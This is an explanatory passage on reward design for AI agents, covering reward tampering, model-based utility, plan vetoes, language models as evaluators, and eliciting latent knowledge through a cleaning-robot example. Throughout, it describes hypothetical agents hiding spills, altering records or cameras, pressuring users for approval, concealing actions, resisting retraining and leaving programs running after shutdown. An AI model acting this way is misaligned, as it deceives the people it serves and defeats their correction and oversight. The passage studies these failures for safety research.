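Byrnes wrote his essay in reply to *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 proposal by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, using rewards based on measurable quantities such as profit, exam results and energy use. A neural network would choose and combine these measurements to suit each user's goal. For someone who wanted to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. The network would also adjust the reward based on how satisfied the user said they were, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of independent learning.

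This is a more flexible form of the recorded-rating design. Byrnes points out that an agent could raise a step count by taking the tracker from its owner and attaching it to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for someone's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Asking users whether they are satisfied adds another signal the agent could manipulate, by pressuring them into giving good feedback. He argues that adjusting the mixture won't help if the agent can score highly on every available mixture by doing something dangerous.

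Silver discusses this worry in a podcast that Byrnes quotes. He suggests that a system supporting human well-being would detect people's distress as soon as it began to do harm, and would change its behavior. He also says that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that the problem needs an enormous amount of research.

This kind of feedback should work for mistakes that people notice and can still undo. If the household finds the tracker on a paint shaker, they can take it off and change the reward. Byrnes accepts that switching a system off, changing its reward and trying again works well today. He expects this method to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding what it is doing. Rating a plan afterwards is also too late if the plan was to change how ratings work.

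An agent that cared only about the next hour would have less reason to attempt such plans. The inequality for testing the record gives the same result, because the test is rarely worth running when little work remains. But Silver and Sutton want agents that can pursue goals over months or years. Byrnes agrees, with regret, that very capable systems will probably need to do so. He also admits that the published proposal is vague and that he may have misread how the two levels of learning fit together.

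### Scoring the photograph in advance

The photograph design removes the incentive to alter the record. The planner predicts the photograph that each plan will produce and scores it immediately with the present reward model, instead of predicting the rating that will arrive later. A plan to alter the record gets 0 because its photograph still shows the spill.

Daniel Dewey proposed agents of this general kind in *Learning What to Value* (2011). Abram Demski, in *Stable Pointers to Value* (2017), compares the change to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. An agent that maximises "whatever the scoring module outputs" can succeed by replacing the module, whereas an agent that uses its current module to compare futures will also apply it to the future in which the module has been replaced, and will usually find nothing to gain. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent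 incentives to avoid reward tampering*, call this design principle current-RF (reward function) optimisation and describe how it avoids tampering with the reward function.

Suppose the robot could stop cleaning after replacing its reward model with one that gives every photograph a 1. In the recorded-rating design, this plan would earn a perfect score for as long as the robot runs. In the photograph design, the present model scores the resulting pictures of dirty floors at 0, so the planner rejects the plan.

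The robot still prefers the rug, because the reward model scores only the photograph. It would also tape a picture of a spotless kitchen in front of the lens if it had one. In his essay, Cohen makes much the same criticism of current-RF optimisation. He thinks the real danger is that the agent will control the observations on which its reward function depends. He considers the danger that it will change the function itself largely imaginary, because an agent that knows its reward function and doesn't model it as something it can change has no reason to change it.

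Another of Byrnes's essays, *Reward Function Design*, gives an example of the gap. A nearby spider is bad whether or not an animal can see it. If the animal's reward circuit can detect only visible spiders, the animal may learn to feel better by closing its eyes. Byrnes thinks human brains avoid this because the reward circuit also responds to what a person is thinking, so the thought of a hidden spider is unpleasant too. Nearly all the reward functions in the research literature depend only on visible behaviour and the outside world. He argues that an agent trained on such rewards can't distinguish a penalty for stealing from a penalty for getting caught.

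Using the present reward model also causes a problem when that model is wrong. Suppose it scores a pine-scented kitchen at 0.8 and an unscented one at 0.6, but the household hates pine and wants to retrain the robot. The planner predicts that a retrained robot will stop using pine, which the present model scores 0.2 lower per cleaning, so the method that protects against tampering also gives the robot a reason to resist correction.

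A designer could have the planner predict every future as though nobody would ever retrain the reward model, so that the robot would gain nothing by preventing retraining. Cohen considers a similar idea for an off-switch, in which the agent's predictions all assume that nobody will press the button. He argues that such an agent has no reason to guard the button, but that it may already have started something that continues after it is off, such as another program working towards the same end. A mopping robot is unlikely to do this, but an agent that can write and run software might.

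### Scoring the floor itself

The floor design scores the world model's estimate of whether the floor is clean, which removes the advantage of the rug. Hibbard arrived at this idea partly by thinking about his dogs (*Model-based Utility Functions*, 2011). He couldn't see or hear them, so he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs as his mental model represented them, not about any sight or sound, so he had a reason to avoid anything that would make the model wrong.

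Hibbard's agent first learns a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then computes the utility of a history by averaging over the hidden events $z$ that may lie behind it:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

If the utility is 1 when the floor is clean and 0 otherwise, the sum is the probability that the floor is clean, given everything the robot has seen and done.

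Including the robot's own actions is essential. Suppose floors are clean half the time, a clean floor always looks tidy in a photograph, and a dirty floor looks tidy one time in ten because a rug hides the dirt. Given only a tidy photograph, the chance that the floor is clean is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. But the robot's history also includes laying a rug over a spill, which lowers the chance to about 0.

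Hibbard demonstrates the design in a tiny artificial world with three hidden yes-or-no variables. The variables follow a repeating cycle, except that one of them takes the wrong value 1% of the time. The agent can observe two of the variables and earns 1 for each step on which it matches the third. It also has a delusion box, which can overwrite both observations with any values. Hibbard proves that the agent will not use the box, because losing its observations would lower its expected utility. Without them, it would still match the third variable 96% of the time after 7 steps, but only about 72% of the time after 70.

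The proof covers one example and doesn't show that all such agents are safe. The result also depends on the world being partly random. In a world with no randomness, an agent that had learned the rules would need no further observations, and Hibbard notes that its utility function would then give it no reason to keep observing. He separately proves that, under some standard assumptions, agents won't choose to modify their own utility functions.

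The design depends heavily on the world model, since an error about the floor is now also an error about how well the robot is doing. On a web page about this work, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad world model will have simpler troubles first. He gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is true of errors that affect everything the robot does, but an error about damp under rugs could last for years because it would seldom interfere with anything else.

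An engineer can also spoil the design by having the planner predict the wrong thing. The planner has to use today's world model to predict whether the floor will be clean tomorrow. If it instead predicts what tomorrow's world model will output, the robot can succeed by damaging its moisture sensor tonight, so that tomorrow's model shows a dry floor. The distinction Demski draws for reward models therefore applies to world models too. The planner must use either kind of model to judge possible futures, rather than choose actions for their effect on the model's later output.

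The floor design also needs somebody to identify "clean floor" inside a learned world model, which is difficult. If the robot has to work out from ratings what it should care about, the ambiguity that Cohen and his co-authors describe comes back. A floor score also ignores everything except the floor, so if locking the family out of the kitchen would keep the floor clean 99 times in 100, the robot will prefer that to mopping.

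### Vetoing plans that people would object to

To deal with such plans, the veto design forecasts whether the householder would object if she knew everything about a plan and its results. It blocks any plan with more than a 10% chance of an objection, however well the plan scores. Locking the kitchen would presumably be blocked, as are the plans involving the rug and the altered record. Another part of the system then chooses among the remaining plans.

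Two recent proposals develop this approach for much more capable systems. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals in the world. Its world model would generate theories to explain the data, and a second component would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of their uncertainty. The system could serve as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another agent's action will cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for a world model, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that supplies checkable evidence that a system meets the specification. Any such guarantee holds only to the extent that the world model is accurate.

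In both proposals, people still have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept, because forecasts alone settle neither.

Small risks add up over many plans. If each mopping has an independent 2% chance of an objection, the chance of at least one objection in 35 moppings is about 51%. At the 10% limit, the chance passes one half after seven plans. A builder who wants a year without objections therefore has to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each plan. The robot also needs something to do when no plan passes, and waiting isn't always safe, because somebody may slip on the spill.

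A more serious objection is that a planner that searches widely will find the veto's errors, just as it finds those of a reward model. If the veto misses one harmful plan in 500 and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 different harmful plans gets through is 33%. With 2,000 plans, it is 98%. The planner will choose the plan that got through whenever it scores higher than mopping, even without any intent to deceive. The builder can limit how many plans the planner submits, and can withhold the veto's exact forecasts so that the planner can't use them to improve a bad plan step by step. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests having another agent search for situations that a learned reward system rates highly but people rate badly. The builder could find the veto's mistakes the same way and train on them, though the searching agent would have to be more capable,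 in some sense, than the planner.

The veto is also less useful if it depends on the same world model as the planner, because both will then make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues write that a simulated evaluation is good evidence only if the evaluator is independent enough of the system it evaluates and covers the conditions in which that system will work.

In his essay, Cohen doubts the value of a related safeguard, in which a person approves each action before the agent takes it. An agent that needs a long series of actions to gain control of its reward must already avoid looking suspicious, so he thinks the check adds almost nothing, even if a perfect automatic copy of the person does the checking. This is a strong criticism of a veto that forecasts how she would react to the description of a plan, because she might well agree if the robot described the rug as "restoring the appearance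 of the kitchen".

Forecasting what she would object to if she were fully informed avoids that criticism, because she would then know about the spill. But nobody is ever fully informed, so the engineer has no direct record of what the veto is supposed to forecast. *What Values May an AI Learn?* makes a similar point about training a system to do "what the human wants". If this means what she would like if she knew all the consequences, it is more complicated to learn than whether she will like a piece of text. For spills, she can become informed enough by inspecting the results before giving an opinion, but this is much harder for effects that take twenty years to appear.

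Forecasts can also change what they forecast. Suppose the household sees each forecast on a screen. When the screen shows a low risk, the household members don't look under the rug, and they object 5% of the time. When it shows a high risk, they look, and they object 80% of the time. Either a 5% or an 80% forecast would therefore be accurate if shown, but only the 5% forecast would let the robot use the rug. A system that chose its forecasts only for accuracy would rank the two equally. If it were also rewarded for certainty, it would choose 5%, much as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent chooses inputs that are easy to predict.

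The engineer can instead train the system to predict the chance of an objection if nobody sees the forecast, using cases where nobody saw it, so that reactions to the forecast don't feed back into it. The robot's work can still change what people object to over the years. A family whose robot has always mopped with a pine-scented cleaner may come to think that a kitchen without the smell is dirty, and a veto based on accurate forecasts would then start to block unscented mopping.

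## Taking the evaluator from a general predictive model

A builder who needs a reward model or a veto for the cleaning robot can start with a large language model instead of hiring people to label photographs. Large language models learn to predict text, and a lot of text consists of people praising, complaining and arguing about what somebody should have done. A model that predicts this text well must also predict many human judgements, including what people think of someone who hides a spill under a rug. If a builder can extract an evaluator from such a model, a reward model starts to look like one part of a good world model. This is the best practical argument that the two are the same kind of thing.

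The builder can prompt the model for a judgment, compare its probabilities before and after preference training, or use its ordinary text probabilities as scores. How strongly each method supports the argument depends on where the preference comes from.

### Asking the model to judge

The simplest method is to show a language model a question and an answer and ask whether the answer is good. An engineer can use the written reply or the probability the model gives to a particular next word, such as "Yes". The probability gives a finer grade than a yes or no.

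*TOPReward* (2026) applies this to robots, using a model that accepts video as well as text. The prompt states that a video shows a robot completing a certain task and asks whether this is true. The reward comes from the probability the model gives to the word "True", which separated successes from failures more clearly than the alternatives. This avoids asking the model for a mark out of ten, which it might give inconsistently. Engineers can also track the robot's progress by scoring the video up to any moment. However, putting the same question in the usual chat format can make the scores much worse, so they depend partly on things unrelated to the robot.

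The probability the model assigns to "True" is a forecast about text. Suppose it is 0.85 for a video of a mopped floor that is still wet, and 0.90 for a video of a rug with a spill under it. The model may have missed the spill, or it may have represented the spill but predicted what a person watching the video would write. The builder also has to state the task, and the same network would give different scores for "clean the floor" and "make the kitchen look tidy".

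General-purpose judges have had mixed results. Lee and colleagues found them only a little better than chance at picking the better of two programs. They came close to StateFactory, however, at scoring progress in text environments. A judge needs no new labels, and a builder can change its standard by rewriting a sentence.

### The reward in the difference between two policies

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a reward in a language model by a different route. They started from reinforcement learning with the usual penalty on divergence from a reference policy, normally the same language model before this training. With π for the policy, $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and β for the strength of the penalty, the training maximises

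$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

For the policy $\pi_r$ that does best on this objective, the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one depends on the reward:

$$\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Answers with higher rewards gain probability at the expense of the others, and $Z(x)$ keeps the total at 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two policies:

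$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Suppose someone asks how to deal with a spill, and the reference policy recommends mopping it up 40% of the time and covering it with a rug 60%. If mopping has a reward of 1, the rug has a reward of 0 and β is 1, the best policy recommends mopping about 64% of the time. The logarithm of 0.64/0.40 is about 0.48, and that of 0.36/0.60 is about −0.52. Adding the logarithm of $Z$, about 0.52, to each recovers the original rewards of 1 and 0.

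The term with $Z$ is hard to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one answer's score from another's. Engineers can therefore put the log-ratios into the usual loss and train the policy on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, this method did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a conversation.

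Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, this formula can express every reward function that the Bradley–Terry model allows, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The score is therefore only meaningful for comparing answers to the same prompt.

The identity closely connects reward models and policies, but it doesn't show that text prediction supplies the reward. Before preference training the two policies are the same, so the log-ratio is 0 for every answer, good or bad. Any later difference between them comes from the comparisons. Reversing every label would produce a policy with the opposite preferences, and the identity would still hold.

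Rafailov and colleagues distinguish what a model should represent from what it should do. They want a language model to represent a misconception that half of people hold, but not to assert it in half of its answers.

### A reward in any text predictor

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that any language model trained to predict the next token contains a general reward model, even before anyone collects preference data.

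Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. The method they chose looks for a soft Q-function, $Q(s,a)$. This estimates the total reward that follows from choosing token $a$ after text $s$, including a bonus for keeping choices varied. The method assumes that the expert chooses tokens with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\!\big(Q(s,a')/\alpha\big)}$$

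where α sets the amount of variety. It then finds the $Q$ that makes the expert's recorded choices most likely. A language model turns its raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities with the same formula, and its training also makes recorded text as likely as possible. The logits are therefore a solution to the inverse problem.

To get from $Q$ to a reward for a single token, one subtracts the value $V$ of the text that results:

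$$\hat r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s') = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$$

Here $V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a} \exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$. The last two terms are another case of potential shaping. Over a whole answer they cancel, except at the prompt:

$$\hat r(\text{answer}) = \alpha \log \pi(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) + V(\text{prompt})$$

The hidden reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Li and colleagues point out that answers that are common in the training data therefore tend to get higher rewards.

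Suppose 60% of the household advice in a model's training text recommends rugs and 40% recommends mops. With α at 1, the rewards are −0.51 for the rug and −0.92 for the mop, ignoring the shared term. The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between these rewards back into a 60% chance that an evaluator prefers the rug. A policy trained only to maximise the reward would recommend the rug every time.

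The proof turns a forecast into a preference by assuming that the training data come from nearly optimal experts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists this condition and one other, that adding a token has a deterministic result, which is true of text. The assumption about experts is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, and it is hard to believe of text from the whole internet. *LC-ERD* (2026), which reuses the proof, describes the reward more modestly, as reflecting the logical consistency of the data.

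Li and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the inferred preferences can be from the expert's. If the model's log-probability for every token is within ε of the expert's, and the answer has $H$ tokens, their probabilities of preferring one answer differ by at most $\alpha H \varepsilon / 2$. For an answer of 200 tokens with α at 1 and ε at 0.01, this limit is 1, which any two probabilities satisfy. The actual difference may be much smaller, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

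Their main test used RM-Bench, a collection of paired answers in which a reward model has to pick the better answer in each pair. The methods in the first three rows below all used the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the last two rows show reward models trained for the purpose.

| Method | All pairs | Hardest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the answer | 70.2% | 49.4% |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 64.6% | 57.8% |
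| Asking which of the two answers is better | 61.4% | 51.7% |
| Skywork reward model, 8 billion parameters | 70.1% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron reward model, 340 billion parameters | 69.5% | 56.1% |

The average is impressive for a method that needs no training, although its 0.1-point lead over Skywork is too small to mean much. On the hardest pairs the method did no better than chance, and asking the same network a direct question worked better.

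The test also doesn't show that text prediction alone produced the evaluator. The 7-billion-parameter model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Such training usually includes examples of good answers and often preference comparisons, so some of the model's ability to judge answers may have come from it. Testing whether text prediction alone is enough would require a model trained only to predict ordinary text.

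In another test, Li and colleagues changed the instructions at the start of the prompt to suit academic, business, literary or entertainment readers. The reward picked the preferred academic answer 77% of the time with the academic instructions, but only 32% of the time with the literary ones. Li and colleagues present this as flexibility, which is useful. It also suggests that the network can predict the tastes of many different readers, and that whoever writes the prompt decides whose tastes become the standard.

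They also trained a mathematics model with its own log-probabilities as the reward, and its average score on five sets of problems rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. Favouring probable answers may help because correct solutions tend to agree while mistakes vary. By their argument, a second round would add nothing, because the new policy is already the best one for the reward implicit in it. They warn that the method could strengthen a model's existing biases, because it may reward itself for errors that fit the patterns it has learned. They suggest occasional corrections from people or fixed rules.

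### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 should make people at MIRI more optimistic about alignment. His argument was about writing down a function that reflects what people value, a task MIRI had called hard. He treated this as separate from whether an advanced AI would misunderstand people, which he accepted MIRI had never expected.

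MIRI often illustrated the danger with a badly specified wish. Someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a machine throws her out of it. A broom ordered to fill a cauldron floods the room. Barnett argued that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person, and in plain text that a builder could read and use. A builder could therefore use GPT-4 in place of a hand-written function for evaluating outcomes. Barnett didn't claim that this would make another system pursue the outcomes GPT-4 judged good.

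Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict easily what people would approve of. He considered getting human values into a system's predictions a different and easier problem than getting them into its preferences. In his view, the complexity of those values matters because it increases how much has to pass through an unreliable process. He compared progress in prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be real progress on a part that was never the obstacle.

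Barnett thought this answered a claim he hadn't made, since he had separated specifying values from caring about them. One participant in the discussion noticed that the two men also seem to mean different things by "human values". Barnett means roughly what people say when asked what they value or what they would do, while Yudkowsky means something closer to what people would endorse if they knew much more and had thought for much longer. GPT-4 could approximate the first fairly well, but the second would require moral ideas and arguments that nobody has had yet, and finding those may be as hard as making discoveries in science.

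Much of Barnett's argument still stands. The cleaning robot needs only a fair idea of what this household would object to, not a finished theory of the good, and a language model provides that idea with much less effort than a programmer would need to specify it. Barnett adds that MIRI itself advised building systems for limited tasks first, and that as late as 2015 MIRI's circle still considered it hard to specify even those tasks safely. Language models are good evidence that specifying them was easier than it looked, at least in familiar cases.

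Yudkowsky's distinction also stands, whichever meaning one uses. A better reward model would not have helped the hotel robot, whose policy didn't consult one.

Critics of Barnett note that "ring a random number and ask whoever answers what is good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. The comparison is a little unfair, because a person on the telephone would be slow and lack most of the context, whereas a language model can be part of the same system as the planner and use the same information. But these advantages don't settle whether the planner will act on the model's verdict.

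Another argument concerns which goals training tends to produce. Suppose training favours simple goals, and each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its chances. With a poor world model, describing what the household really wants might take 1,000 bits, and describing whatever earns its approval might take 990. A better world model might cut these to 30 and 20. The difference is still 10 bits, so the goal of winning approval remains about a thousand times as likely. The goal of doing what the household wants becomes relatively more likely only if its description shrinks by more bits than those of its rivals.

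Some of Barnett's supporters question whether the distinction applies to GPT-4. A chat assistant acts by producing text, so predicting the helpful answer and giving it are the same event. They ask how anyone could know that such a system is "only" predicting, which is a fair challenge to confident claims about what happens inside a language model. The question may not matter in practice for a chat assistant on its own. It matters when a builder connects the model's output to a planner, because the builder then decides which forecast the planner will maximise, and the planner may search far beyond the cases anyone has checked.

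### The diamond in the vault

Even a builder who only wants the truth about an outcome may find it hard to get from a predictive model. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by ARC, the research organisation Paul Christiano founded, illustrates this with the example of a diamond in a guarded vault. A network predicts what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences tamper with the cameras so that the video shows the diamond whatever happens to it. To predict that video correctly, the network may have to represent the tampering internally, even though the video doesn't show it.

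The builder therefore trains a reporter, an extra network that takes the predictor's internal state as input and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers for cases they can understand. At least two reporters would fit those answers. A direct translator converts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer. ARC's *ELK prize results* sets out how they differ:

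| Predicted video | Predicted reality | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond on its pedestal | Diamond on its pedestal | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Diamond on its pedestal | Diamond stolen, cameras altered | "No" | "Yes" |

The labels cannot distinguish the two reporters if people judge every training case correctly, and any mistakes people make favour the human simulator. Suppose altered cameras fool them in 5 cases out of 1,000. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while training counts the direct translator's correct answers in those 5 cases as errors.

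*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the problem in terms of Bayes nets, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached. The predictor and the person have different nets, which share little except the observations. A direct translator maps the hidden causes in the predictor's net to those in the person's. A human simulator translates only the observations and fills in the hidden causes by reasoning as the person would. In its announcement of the report, ARC calls the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty.

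ARC considered penalising the human simulator by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a direct translator gives different answers in two cases that look identical on video. But a reporter could earn this reward by randomising its behaviour. Giving the people more time or better tools would let them label harder cases correctly, but some cases may always be beyond them. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* instead tries to distinguish predictions that the diamond will really stay from predictions that someone will make it appear to stay, by looking for something unusual in how the network arrives at the prediction.

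According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common way to find out what information a network contains is some variation on asking it. For a model that learned by predicting human text, the most likely answer is often what a person would write. If the model is asked about the farmhouse kitchen and has only the photograph as evidence, a reasonable answer is that the floor is clean. Even if it had other evidence of the spill, text prediction alone would reward it for matching what people write, which is close to what a human simulator does.

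The diamond's location is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. So the difficulty arises whenever people's answers are the only guide to what a network represents, even if the builder only wants a description of the world. With an ordinary world model, a recording of what happened would settle the question. A second camera inside the vault would also help here, but only until someone altered it too.

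### Pointing at what people care about

People's preferences are often about things they never observe. John Wentworth named the difficulty this creates for AI builders the pointers problem. *The Pointers Problem* imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a country that the pictures hardly show. The person probably won't notice and will rank that world as highly as a similar one without the genocide, even though they strongly prefer the world without it. A summary of the idea, *the pointers problem distilled*, concludes that an AI trained on such rankings would optimise people's estimates of their values instead of the values themselves.

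On this view, what people value depends on latent variables in their models of the world, such as whether a stranger is suffering or a friend is sincere. A builder who wants a robot to pursue these things has to find what corresponds to them in the robot's model, and this search can fail in several ways.

The robot's model may contain nothing that corresponds to what a person wants. A householder might want her kitchen free of "toxins", but a world model with good chemistry could track thousands of substances without any of them, or any obvious group of them, matching what she means. She may also have no opinion about some variable, because people don't work out the details of their beliefs until they need them. And some of her beliefs may be wrong, so a faithful copy of what she thinks she wants would include the mistake.

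A better world model removes some of these obstacles because it is more likely to represent whatever the builder cares about, but she still has to find the right variable in it. The same is true of the design that scores the predicted floor, although "clean floor" is a much easier variable to find than "sincere friend".

### Whether the evaluator works wherever the world model does

Some people argue that a reward model taken from a world model should succeed or fail along with it. They reason that people's behaviour depends on what they value, so a world model that still predicts their behaviour in a new setting must still represent their values correctly. On this view, an agent with a good enough world model to be dangerous would also have a good enough reward model to be safe.

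The argument is right that the information would be available. But a planner uses a number that some procedure extracts from the world model, and that procedure can fail even if the model doesn't. For example, it might be a human simulator, or it might stop working when retraining rearranges the latent variables.

A good reward model also doesn't guarantee a good policy. In the game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The agent learned to run to the end of the level and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere, although the reward function would still have scored the result correctly. Continuing to train the policy in new settings would help, unless the policy does something irreversible before the training corrects it.

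Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested whether the extraction step can fail on its own. They trained reward models in pairs, with both models in a pair starting from the same language model and using the same comparisons and loss. The explicit reward model in each pair computed rewards with the usual small layer on top of the network's internal representation, while the implicit one used the log-ratio from direct preference optimisation.

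Razin and colleagues ran a simple experiment with prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer the ones that agreed. Both kinds of model learned to rank these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, the explicit models still ranked 100% correctly, while the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly.

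Competition between probabilities helps explain why a score of 2% is far worse than guessing. Suppose every answer is a single word, and training makes "agreed" more likely and "disagree" less likely. Razin and colleagues prove that if only the final layer learns, the log-ratio between two unseen words, such as "certainly" and "never", does not change, so the implicit model can only guess. With longer answers, raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of others with the same meaning. Paraphrases of good answers may then become less likely while paraphrases of bad answers become more likely. The explicit model avoids this because answers with similar meanings have similar internal representations.

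With real preference data, the implicit models again did worse when Razin and colleagues paraphrased the answers or translated them into French or Spanish. But when models trained on general chat were tested on mathematics and code, the implicit ones did as well as the explicit ones or better. So neither method is more robust in general. The experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of the gap in the largest current systems is uncertain, though the competition between wordings should be the same.

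These results are evidence against the idea that an evaluator must work wherever its underlying model does. The explicit models found the right ranking of the paraphrases, so the starting networks could evidently support it, but scoring with a different formula got nearly all of the paraphrases wrong.

Razin and colleagues also found that a network can recognize correct answers it cannot produce, even when both tasks use the same probabilities. They trained language models on a puzzle about finding a route that visits every point on a map once and returns to the start. Used as implicit reward models, the networks picked the valid route in 99.3% of new cases, but they never wrote one themselves. In theory, a network can judge correct answers accurately if training raises their probability by only a limited factor. If a correct route starts with a probability of one in a billion, a model could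 score it clearly above the wrong ones while still producing it less than once in a million attempts.

Other researchers have looked for rewards directly in a network's internal states. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) presents SWIFT, which uses simple linear layers to compute a score and a weight for each token, then takes the weighted average. SWIFT outperformed larger reward models while using less than 0.005% as many parameters. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that small classifiers can find reward signals in the internal states of general language models, and that such classifiers transfer well between subjects. Both results are further evidence that a very small read-out can be enough to evaluate answers, but the builder still has to supply examples of good and bad ones.

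In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) pre-train a reward model to measure how much two policies differ. The reward then guides a policy in training towards a target policy. The pre-training can be very general because it doesn't specify which policy is the good one, so somebody has to choose the target afterwards.

Most of these tests measure whether an evaluator agrees with the labels. Where the labellers had been fooled, a direct translator would score lower than a human simulator. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to stage some cases in which they know the truth and the labellers don't. For the cleaning robot, they could hide spills under half the rugs, train the read-out only on what people say about the photographs, and check its answers against what is under each rug.
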